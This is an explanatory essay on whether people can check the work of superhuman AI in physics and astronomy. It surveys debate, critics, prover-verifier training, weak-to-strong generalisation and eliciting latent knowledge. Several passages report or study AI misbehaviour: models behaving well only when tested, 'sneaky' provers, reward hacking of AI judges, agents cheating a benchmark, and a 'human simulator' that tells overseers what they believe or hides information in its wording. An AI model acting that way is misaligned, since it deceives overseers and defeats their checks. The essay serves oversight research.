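One fake signal says little about how often an analysis fails. The catalogue described in GEO600's *The new LIGO-Virgo-KAGRA catalog sets records in precision gravitational-wave astronomy* (2026) lists 390 confirmed gravitational-wave detections since 2015. Suppose that physicists secretly mixed 300 fakes in with such signals and that an AI identified every one correctly. If the AI's true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, then

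probability of no failures in 300 tests = (1 − p)³⁰⁰

A system that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9 per cent, chance of passing all 300 tests. A system that fails more often has even less chance. If a system does pass them all, statisticians say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 per cent. In general, n tests without a failure give a limit of roughly 3/n, so showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 tests. A single failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

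A limit of 1 per cent may not be good enough, because a system that made 10,000 claims a year could meet it and still be wrong about almost 100 of them.

The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. The one-galaxy network was tested on many galaxies, but they came from only 50 universes. Even if it had got all 50 right, its failure rate on new universes of the same kind could still have been as high as about 6 per cent. For new sets of galaxy-formation rules, the 50 universes count as a single test, and one success in one test leaves any failure rate up to 95 per cent possible.

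Unusual cases cause a similar problem, and they are often the ones astronomers most want to know about. If 1 per cent of signals are of some rare type, 300 typical tests will include about three of them. If all three succeed, the upper limit on the failure rate for that type is still 63 per cent.

Finally, testing works only if the system behaves the same way in tests as in real work. Urania's narrow peaks were an accidental failure of this kind, since the designs did well only at the frequencies that the program checked. A more capable AI might recognise a test and behave well only while it lasted, and then even 30,000 successes would be no evidence of how it did the rest of its work. Blind injection offers some protection because the fake signal reaches the analysis in the same form as a real one, but an AI could still tell the fakes apart if it noticed, for instance, that they all came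 from slightly out-of-date software.

### Neutrinos that seemed to beat light

In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, an experiment in Italy, reported that neutrinos were travelling faster than light. Neutrinos are particles with very little mass that pass through rock almost unhindered. These neutrinos had come 730 kilometres through the Earth from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Light would cover that distance in about 2.4 milliseconds, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive about 60 billionths of a second sooner.

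Critics suspected that the long pulses from CERN had blurred the timing. The team repeated the measurement without long pulses, and in November it reported twenty more neutrinos that were again about 60 nanoseconds early, according to *New Chance for Researches on Lorentz Violation* (2012). This was weaker confirmation than it seemed, because all twenty measurements relied on the same clock.

The main fault was in an optical cable that carried the time from a satellite receiver to that clock. According to *Some Considerations on Neutrinos and on the Measurement of their Velocity* (2013), the cable wasn't properly connected, which delayed the signal by 73 nanoseconds. The clock therefore ran late, and the neutrinos appeared to arrive early. A second, smaller error in the clock's calibration had the opposite effect.

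Another detector in the same underground laboratory helped confirm this. About twice a week, a particle from a cosmic ray passed through both detectors, so physicists could compare their clocks. *Uncertainties in Constraints from Pair Production on Superluminal Neutrinos* (2012) reports that the clocks had disagreed by about 73 nanoseconds from mid-2008 until the team repaired the connection at the end of 2011. A third experiment there had timed seven neutrinos and found them travelling at the speed of light. When OPERA repeated its measurement in May 2012 with a better timing system, the neutrinos' arrival time differed from that expected for light by 0.6 nanoseconds, well within the uncertainty, according to *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012).

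Most physicists had rejected the faster-than-light neutrino result long before anyone found the loose cable. In *Hitting the Books*, an extract from his 2023 book on simulations, the cosmologist Pontzen explains that they knew how much evidence supported relativity and thought a faulty measurement was far more likely. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of neutrinos really being that fast was one in a million, and the chance of a hidden timing error of that size was one in a thousand. The early arrivals fit both explanations equally well, so the error would still be a thousand times more likely.

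Astronomy also gave physicists reason to doubt OPERA's claim. In 1987 neutrinos and light reached the Earth from a supernova about 168,000 light years away. If those neutrinos had outpaced light by as much as OPERA's appeared to, they would have arrived about four years before the light, but they arrived only hours before it. They had much less energy than OPERA's neutrinos, so this didn't settle the matter.

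Pontzen thinks this kind of judgement is hard to turn into a rule for a computer. The rule "trust the established theory" would have failed for Mercury, because the theory was wrong. Le Verrier explained Mercury's orbit by proposing an unseen planet, as he had for Uranus, and astronomers spent decades searching for Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist.

Pontzen's warning applies best to programs that only look for patterns in measurements. Language models have since been trained on much of the physics literature, and a current one would probably also identify the clock as a possible source of error. But it could not have found the loose cable in Italy by reading. Someone had to inspect the equipment, and anyone testing an AI's claim by its predictions would have to be just as suspicious of the instruments.

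### Where testing fails

People can't use observations to choose between theories that predict the same things. In 1588 the astronomer Tycho Brahe proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth. His arrangement gives the same planetary positions in the sky as a system in which the Earth moves, so astronomers couldn't decide between the two by measuring those positions. Nobody detected the Earth's motion until the 1720s, when James Bradley found a tiny shift in the apparent positions of stars. By then most astronomers had accepted that the Earth moves, largely because Newton's theory explained why it would. People who couldn't follow an AI's reasoning would have no explanation of this kind to help them choose between its theories.

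Physicists have several candidate theories of quantum gravity, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but no experiment that favours one of them. The Science 2.0 physicist expects that an AI could add another candidate, perhaps a better one, and would use AI to find observations for which the candidates make different predictions. The physicist would not call a theory testable if testing its only distinctive prediction required a particle accelerator as big around as the Earth's orbit.

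Some claims concern places that no telescope can reach. Koberlein writes in *Smaller than it appears* that inflation, the idea that the universe expanded enormously in its first moments, is widely accepted because it solves so many problems, although nobody has observed direct evidence of it. If the model is right, the whole universe is about 10²⁶ times larger than the part astronomers can observe. Koberlein also discusses an argument, based on string theory, that the universe is much smaller. An AI might calculate the true size correctly, but nobody could check the answer by looking beyond the observable part.

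Other claims can be tested, but only after a long wait. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, and LIGO first detected them 99 years later. Ting and colleagues argue that the ability to collect observations is the main limit on discovery in astronomy. They also quote the philosopher C. S. Peirce, who complained of an "overwhelming flood" of hypotheses, each of them costly to verify. An AI could propose many more hypotheses without making telescopes any quicker to build. LISA, a European gravitational-wave observatory with three spacecraft, is due to launch in the mid-2030s. If an AI proposed a new theory of gravity today and only LISA could test it, then for about a decade physicists would have to decide how far to rely on it without knowing whether it was true.

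## Can other AI systems help people judge the work?

Until an instrument can test an AI's theory, people can only examine the argument for it. If the argument is too long or difficult for them, other AI systems might help. Alignment researchers have proposed several ways to do this, all of which rely on people being able to judge a small or disputed point even when they can't judge a whole theory.

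### Splitting the question

Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification in 2018. Ansh, an alignment researcher, describes its basic step, in which a person splits up a task and hands the parts to copies of a language model. The full procedure repeats this step:

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer alone and splits it into easier ones.
2. Copies of a language model answer the easier questions.
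3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train a new model to imitate the person and the helpers together, so that it gives the combined answer directly. This is called distillation.
5. The person moves on to harder questions, with copies of the new model as helpers.

If the person always splits a question into ten, the first new model does the work of ten of the original helpers. Ten copies of that model do the work of 100, and after six rounds a single model does the work of a million. In each round, the person only has to judge how ten answers fit together.

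Errors can build up quickly. Suppose each small answer has a 99 per cent chance of being right, the errors are independent, and a combined answer is right only if all ten of its parts are. A combined answer then has a 90 per cent chance of being right after one round, and a 37 per cent chance after a second round that combines ten answers from the first. Someone would have to catch most of the errors in every round before training passed them on to the next model.

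Like human collaboration, the method works only on questions that divide, and a theory that depends on one very difficult concept might not.

### AI critics

People can also use AI to check an answer without splitting the question into parts. A second model points out possible flaws in the first model's answer, and a person checks those flaws before accepting or rejecting the answer. Physicists benefited from this kind of checking by accident when GPT-6 Astra found errors in the answer keys of *TheoPhysEval*.

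At OpenAI, William Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that a model's critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues found similar results for code. When the code contained naturally occurring errors, raters preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 per cent of the time, though the model sometimes reported problems that didn't exist. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but gave answers that were harder to criticise, so better critics may not make stronger systems any easier to judge.

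*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a judge assess a system stronger than itself. The judges were AI models that had to decide whether a stronger model had correctly solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. In the baseline condition, called consultancy, the stronger model argued unopposed for its own solution. In the other, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution and why.

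The team tested five pairs of models, using a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally. The critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from judges rejecting wrong solutions that they would otherwise have accepted. Letting the two sides reply to each other brought no measurable improvement over a single critique.

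In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no real advantage, and the judges checked less once they had read a critique. One of these judges did its own checking in 67 to 82 per cent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Five pairs are too few to separate the effect of the critic's ability from that of the judge's checking.

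A superhuman critic would easily be better than an astronomer at finding mistakes, but checking its objections would be more of a problem. An astronomer who can't verify an objection is like the novice Goldman describes, who has to decide which expert to believe.

### Writing for a weaker checker

In prover-verifier training, developers reward a model for solutions that a weaker model can verify. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 on school mathematics problems:

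1. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, using problems with known answers.
2. They rewarded a larger model, the prover, for correct solutions that the verifier found convincing.
3. They also trained the prover in a "sneaky" role, in which it earned rewards for wrong solutions that convinced the verifier.
4. They retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution, so that it learned to recognise the tricks, and repeated the process.

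The honest solutions also became easier for people to check in a limited time, even though the verifier in training was always a model. However, the prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer.

Elasky and colleagues note that this training aims at readable reasoning rather than directly at true conclusions. It also requires known answers, so developers would have to hope that a prover trained on solved problems kept writing checkable solutions for unsolved ones.

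### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. Developers would train both systems to win, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than defending one.

An invented example shows how a debate could shorten the judge's work. An AI called Alice claims that dark matter causes the excess gamma rays from the centre of the Milky Way, and another called Bob disputes it. Alice supports her claim with ten sub-claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on through six levels. The sixth level has a million statements that an astronomer could check directly. At a minute each, checking them all would take about eight working years.

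Bob doesn't ask the judge to do that. At each level he picks the sub-claim that he thinks is false:

1. Fast-spinning neutron stars can't explain the excess.
2. There are too few of them near the centre of the galaxy.
3. A radio survey would have found more if they existed.
4. The survey could detect such stars at that distance.
5. The astronomers had calibrated the radio telescope correctly.
6. The brightness they entered for a reference source matches the catalogue.

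The judge looks up two numbers and compares them. If they differ, Alice loses. If all of Alice's sub-claims are true, Bob loses, because every path he could choose ends in a true statement.

The debaters have led the judge down one path of six steps instead of making the judge check a million end points. Bob did most of the work, because he had to know which path to take. The judge still had to understand each sub-claim well enough to see that the claim above depended on it.

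### What debate can do in theory

Debate is related to interactive proofs, in which a weak checker questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. For example, a colour-blind checker can use one to find out whether two otherwise identical balls have different colours. The checker shows the prover the balls, hides them, decides at random whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. A prover who sees different colours can always answer correctly. If the colours are the same, the prover can only guess, and has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row, so 20 correct answers are strong evidence that the colours differ.

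Debate adds a second prover, who argues against the first. Irving and colleagues showed that a judge who can do only a polynomial amount of work can then decide any problem in the class PSPACE, provided that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, *Debate is efficient with your time*). PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length, however long the computer takes. It includes all of NP, and most computer scientists believe that it is larger.

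One piece of evidence is enough to confirm a "yes" answer to an NP problem. PSPACE also covers claims of the form "Alice has a move such that, whatever Bob replies, Alice has another move such that…", with the judge deciding the result at the end. One such claim is that the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A poor player may not know who should win, but can find out by watching two perfect players finish the game.

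Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge checks only whether that step follows from its two inputs. For a calculation with m elementary steps,

number of bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(m) + 3

A million steps therefore require about 23 bits: 20 to find out which step Bob means, and three for its inputs and result.

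Unlike the debaters in the PSPACE result, real AI systems have limited computing power, and unlike its judge, people make mistakes even on simple questions.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Limited computing power leads to the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes an argument that both sides know is wrong, but neither can find the mistake. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020 after it came up in experiments.

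For example, suppose Alice claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two 1,000-digit primes. Both debaters can quickly learn from a standard test that the number has factors, but not what they are. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but he can't find out which without factoring the number, which is practically impossible.

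If the gamma-ray argument had one false end point that Bob couldn't locate, he would have to guess at every level. His chance of reaching the flaw would be (1/10)⁶, or one in a million. In almost every debate, the judge would check a true statement and declare Alice the winner.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the flaw:

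1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns probabilities to the sub-claims.
3. Alice picks a sub-claim for which she thinks Bob's probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that sub-claim in the same way, until a person judges a simple statement at the end.

Alice's rewards after the start depend on how wrong Bob's probabilities are and whether she correctly says they are too high or too low. If one of her ten sub-claims is false and nobody knows which, Bob can give each a 90 per cent chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his figure will be off by only a tenth. If she does the same at the next level, it will be off by at most a hundredth. She therefore gains very little from a flaw she can't find herself.

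The method relies on two main assumptions. An honest Alice must be able to answer every sub-question that her argument raises, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts cause only a limited doubt about the conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies support. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its sub-claims, ρ is 10, because a 10 per cent chance of error in each could be enough to make it certain that one of them is wrong.

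Bob can defeat a delicate argument by doubting many of its parts, even if the argument is correct, so the method would reject some true theories. It works better for a claim about dark matter that rests on several separate kinds of observation than for a long derivation in which every line matters. A proof assistant could check the derivation, though, if somebody formalised it.

The guarantee may also require Bob to have much more computing power than Alice. The ratio includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of sub-claims at each level. This factor is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for ten. It would therefore be better to divide an argument with a million end points into two parts at each of 20 levels than into ten parts at each of six.

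The first version of the paper had a mistake in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three researchers found and corrected it, and are now co-authors. The corrected guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a dishonest Alice could still win on some of them.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found rules that work for each question separately. Bob can object that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, and she loses if he is right. Otherwise he picks one of her sub-claims at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument.

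In the gamma-ray example, suppose that a claim is true if at least six of its ten sub-claims are true, and that Alice says all ten are. If the claim is false, at least five of the ten must be false, so Bob has at least a one-in-two chance of picking a false one at random. Over six levels, his chance of reaching a false end point is at least (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. About 190 debates would give him a 95 per cent chance of exposing Alice at least once. If a claim were true only when all ten sub-claims were true, he would need about three million debates for the same chance.

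Li and colleagues also prove that other rules can't do much better if they treat human judgement as a black box that gives verdicts but has no known structure the debaters could use. Allowing many more kinds of argument would require knowing something about how people reach their verdicts.

### Experiments with debate

Akbir Khan and colleagues reported encouraging results in 2024. Judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, while two stronger models that could read them argued for different answers and quoted passages. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with debate and 60 per cent without it, while model judges were right 76 per cent of the time with debate and 48 per cent without it.

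In another 2024 study, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges. For some of the problems, in mathematics, coding and logic, the judges had the same information as the debaters. Debate helped less on these problems and didn't consistently beat having the judges answer alone. This suggests much of the gain in the story experiment came from the quotations. An astronomer who can't follow an AI's theory may still have all the relevant data, so these problems are closer to that case.

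Joshua Engels and colleagues studied four games, including debate, in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They rated models by Elo, the system chess players use, in which a 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss. They then calculated the chance that a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger system, could control a system 400 points above the first overseer. The chance was highest in debate, at about 52 per cent, and it fell as the gap grew.

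Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used science and technology questions that their human judges often couldn't answer. They asked 507 people, recruited online, about subjects such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange either between AI systems or with a single one, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the subject. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 took three turns each, of at most 100 words.

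| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, with one AI arguing for one answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvement after debate is unlikely to be due to chance, but it looks larger than it is. The debate group started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two statements, so some people could have improved just by giving up a false belief and guessing. The group's final score was about 8 percentage points better than guessing. Judges who were at least 85 per cent confident were right three times in four, so confidence was a useful guide, but these judges made up only 28 per cent of the total.

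The AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 per cent.

Carro and colleagues also let panels of seven AI judges discuss each debate, with some judges told to start from a false belief. When all seven were copies of one model, outvoted judges gave up a right answer about twice as often as a wrong one. In panels of different models, outvoted judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones. This fits the earlier worry about AI systems that make the same mistakes.

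Experts knew the answers to all these questions. One question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight, which a judge could look up. The judges lacked facts more than they lacked the ability to follow the reasoning. Like the sandwiching trial, the study did not test questions that no expert can answer, which matter most for step 4.

### Training the debaters

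Debate might also stop working once developers train the debaters to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind with competition-style mathematics problems. They trained a model to convince a smaller AI judge that its solutions were right, both with and without a critic arguing against it. The judge never saw the correct answers, which the researchers used only to measure the results.

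Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised the model's peak accuracy slightly, from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, and kept its accuracy high for much longer. When trained with the correct answers, the model reached 77.3 per cent. The judge could solve about 67 per cent of the problems itself, so it was only moderately weaker than the model it judged.

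This worked only because the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long critiques. But some subtle flaws in an astrophysical theory would take more than 150 words to explain. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the AI systems cooperate to reduce their disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can verify. That would remove the direct incentive to win, though the judge would still depend on the systems to choose the right points.

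### Untrained raters and string theory

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that splitting questions and staging debates would help enough on very difficult work. He thinks a huge team of people who do small paid tasks online would be poorly placed to evaluate new research in string theory, even if someone divided the work into many pieces and AI systems debated the relevant points for them. Professional string theorists might be in the same position if an AI produced string theory beyond human ability.

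To judge a debate, a rater must be able to tell whether the sub-claims, taken together, would establish the main claim. Someone who has never heard of the objects that string theorists study can't do that, although the theory of debate seems to suggest they could judge the work, because each rater would only have to check something simple. The debaters could explain every term, but they might end up having to teach the raters string theory.

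Researchers could test the first half of Carlsmith's example, but not the second, by giving untrained raters published results that specialists have already assessed. String theorists would start with far more relevant concepts than untrained raters, so they might do much better unless the AI's theory relied on concepts that were new to them too.

Carlsmith is more hopeful that people can judge research by AIs that match the best human experts. He points out that people have a good record of evaluating work in sciences where they can use experiments and formal methods. He expects more trouble with theoretical physics that makes no testable predictions, though mathematics can still help there.

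### How science reaches truths that nobody knew

Scientists have often established things that nobody knew beforehand and that no authority could confirm. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, suggests studying how they do it and training AI systems in similar ways. He describes four mechanisms:

- **Outcomes:** some ideas solve practical problems or correctly predict experiments, and others don't.
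- **Peer review:** researchers judge one another's work and give credit for what they approve of.
- **Good faith:** people who care about a problem work on it for a long time and share what they find, including their failures.
- **Markets:** investors back a promising idea before anyone knows whether it will succeed, and make money if they are right.

Hubinger groups debate with peer review because both reward convincing a judge. He is sceptical of relying on that incentive. In several sciences, researchers under pressure to publish produced striking results that others couldn't reproduce.

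He is keener on markets, which he thinks researchers have neglected as a way of training AI. Developers could train one model to forecast what people will eventually discover, and reward another for ideas that change those forecasts. In gravity research, the first model might forecast what LISA will measure in the 2030s, and the second would earn a reward for an argument that changed the forecast. But until LISA produced data, the reward would be only as reliable as the forecasting model.

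Hubinger also thinks that much of the best science comes from good faith. Developers can reward successful predictions or favourable reviews, but he considers it an open question how to train a model to act in good faith. If developers rewarded a model for seeming to care about the truth, it might learn only to seem that way.

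## Can people trust the system when they cannot judge its answers?

Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can study the book or find out about the professors who wrote it. Carlsmith uses this example to distinguish output-focused from process-focused evaluation. In the first, people examine the work itself, which critics and debate can help them do. In the second, they examine whatever produced the work, which for an AI means the system and its training. Most real judgements mix the two, but the less people can judge the output, the more they have to rely on what they know about the process.

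Astronomers trust colleagues' claims that they can't check themselves, and they usually have good evidence that the colleague was trying to get the right answer and not just to please a referee. Similar evidence about an AI is harder to find. Carlsmith describes the problem as predicting how a system will generalise from questions where people can check its answers to questions where they can't. To make that prediction, people can experiment on the system's behaviour or study its internal workings. He also mentions a possible shortcut, training an AI to imitate a trusted researcher so well that people can trust it wherever they would trust the researcher. But this can't be done for work that is beyond every researcher, because there is nobody to imitate.

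### A weak teacher and a strong student

A system might generalise well even from teachers who know less than it does. If a model can already tell a real signal from a detector fault, people only have to show it that this is the task, and labels with some mistakes might be enough for that. Researchers call it weak-to-strong generalisation when a stronger model trained on a weaker supervisor's flawed labels does better than the supervisor.

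Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI by using a small language model in place of the human:

1. They trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on correct answers to a task.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, making mistakes, and the team trained a larger model, the student, on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. They called its performance the strong ceiling.

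*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) and other later studies have kept this design. The result is a single number:

performance gap recovered = (trained student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, the student 70 per cent and the ceiling model 80 per cent, the student has recovered 10 of the 20 percentage points between supervisor and ceiling, which gives a score of 0.5. A score of 0 means the student only matched its supervisor, and a score of 1 means the flawed labels did not reduce its accuracy.

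The largest student was GPT-4, and the smallest supervisors were about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On 22 language tasks, the students almost always did better than their supervisors. With the weakest supervisor, the strongest student recovered a median of about 25 per cent of the gap. This rose to nearly 80 per cent when the team also rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels.

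Students did less well on other tasks. On chess puzzles, they recovered more than 40 per cent of the gap when they were only slightly stronger than the supervisor, but almost nothing with the weakest supervisors. When they had to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer, they usually recovered only about 10 per cent. Training from human feedback depends on this prediction, and Burns and colleagues concluded that such training will probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

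### Mistakes that a student can copy

How much a student improves on its supervisor depends on the kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. For example, a supervisor might label 1,000 signals as real or as detector faults and get 700 right. If the 300 mistakes are random, about 70 per cent of the labels in any large group of similar signals are correct, so a student that learns the most common label for each group will be right nearly every time. If the supervisor instead mislabels every short burst and nothing else, the student learns to do the same and is also right only 70 per cent of the time.

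Burns and colleagues found the same pattern. When they replaced the supervisor's mistakes with random ones, the student was much more accurate than its labels, but when the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, it hardly improved on them. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's verdict to every question so the student could copy it. The average gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and from about 0.8 to 0.046 with the reward for confidence.

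People probably make the kind of mistakes that a student can copy. If astronomers share a mistaken assumption, their labels will all be wrong in the same way. A superhuman system that had read most of what people have written would also be very good at predicting what they would say. Copying was less of a problem in the experiment because the large models were bad at imitating small ones, and the largest students copied the fewest mistakes.

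Their training text also included human writing on many of the test subjects, so it probably contained some of the right answers. That would not be true of questions that no human can solve. Burns and colleagues partly addressed this problem by testing image models that had been trained without labels. A supervisor that was 56.6 per cent accurate trained a student to 64.2 per cent, against a ceiling of 74.9, so the student recovered about two-fifths of the gap. Flawed teaching can therefore draw out knowledge a model already has, at least when the task is recognising objects in photographs.

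### Later results

Later theory helps explain how a student can outperform its supervisor. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers a student that is right 60 per cent of the time, learns from a supervisor that is right 70 per cent of the time, and ends up at 75 per cent. It attributes the gain to the two having learned different things. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that accuracy alone can't identify the best supervisor, because the result depends on which of the supervisor's errors the student inherits. According to *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a student with suitable earlier training improves until noise in its supervisor's labels prevents further gains.

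Developers can try to remove the bad labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) predicts from the supervisor's internal states which of its labels are correct, and trains the student on those. In tests of general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, this matched and sometimes beat training on correct answers. But the filter has to be trained to recognize correct labels, and astronomers could train it only on questions they had already settled. For supervisors with systematic biases, *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) proposes retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about. This would help with short bursts only if the student had not already become confident in the wrong rule.

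*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible warning sign in models that learn from scarce or unreliable rewards. Models that reached their maximum reward quickly had memorised instead of learning, while those that generalised kept improving for a long time. Developers can track how quickly the reward rises without knowing the correct answers.

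The largest reported gain came in April 2026, from AI systems doing the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a supervisor with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and a student with four billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods to predict which chat replies people prefer, and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent.

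Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, when the team tried the methods beyond the original test, the best one recovered 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding. Another recovered 75 per cent in mathematics but made coding worse. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, a method found by the agents produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic calls this method the most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one that had recovered 78 per cent in the original test. The trial covered only this method, with a simple way of scoring answers, so it doesn't rule out success with another method.

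The agents couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and use the scores to guide their search. No one could score predictions this way on an open question in cosmology, because there would be no answer key. Agents also found ways to cheat. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and told the student to choose that answer. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries, which was possible because they understood the task.

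### The diamond in the vault

A student model that copies its supervisor's mistakes may still have worked out the right answer. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described the problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out, which they called eliciting latent knowledge.

In one thought experiment, an AI guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Its owners watch the vault through a camera and train the AI to predict what the camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The AI might have modelled the theft in detail to predict the image, while the owners saw a diamond and suspected nothing. The owners want to ask the AI whether the diamond is still there, so they train it to answer questions using cases in which they know the truth.

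*Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, a 2026 paper on a possible remedy, describes two ways the model could learn to answer. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents about the vault. A "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from the limited evidence, so it would say the diamond is safe.

In an astronomical version, a model has learned to predict the output of gamma-ray and radio telescopes. To do this, it has inferred that fast-spinning neutron stars cause the excess gamma rays from the centre of the Milky Way, but an astronomer with the same data would conclude that dark matter does. Asked what causes the excess, a direct translator would answer "neutron stars" and a human simulator would answer "dark matter".

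Training can't distinguish a direct translator, which reports what the model has inferred, from a simulator, which gives the answer the astronomers would believe, if the astronomers mark only questions they are sure of and are always right about those. The model's inference and the astronomers' belief then agree, so both score full marks. If the astronomers are sometimes wrong, training favours the simulator. Suppose they mark 10,000 answers and are mistaken about 200 of the questions. The simulator scores 10,000 because it always gives the answer they believe. A direct translator that has inferred the truth every time scores 9,800, because they mark its correct answers to those 200 questions wrong.

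### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and his co-authors wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they rejected a proposal if they could find one plausible counterexample. The table lists four remedies that they or later researchers suggested, adapted to the gamma-ray case.

| Remedy | How a human simulator could still pass |
|---|---|
| Give the astronomers who mark the answers better data and AI assistants. | It predicts what these better-informed astronomers would believe. |
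| Favour simple or fast ways of answering, because simulating a person takes a lot of computation. | If the model's theory uses concepts very unlike human ones, translating them could take even more. |
| Require all the answers to be consistent. | A careful astronomer's beliefs are mostly consistent too. |
| Reward answers that help a second AI make predictions. | It hides the useful information in its choice of words, while the plain meaning stays what the astronomer expects. |

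Nobody knows how likely any of these possibilities is. A remedy that fails in the worst case might still work on most real systems.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* describes another approach, which trains a model under oversight ranging from poor to good and tells it each time how good the oversight is. After training, people ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The model may have learned that better evaluators' judgments are closer to the truth. But no ideal evaluator took part in the training, so the model could instead answer as the best astronomer it can simulate would.

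Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a theorem about part of this problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They represent the world as a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to effects. A variable is observable to someone who has direct access to it and latent otherwise. In their example, an AI answers questions about the weather from measurements of temperature, rain and wind. Sunshine affects the measurements but nobody measures it, so the developers can't base a reward on whether the AI is right about sunshine.

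One proof shows that no training method that gives feedback only on a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if every piece of feedback is correct. A system could do as well in training as an honest one by giving the answers its evaluators would give. The result also applies to systems that only answer questions.

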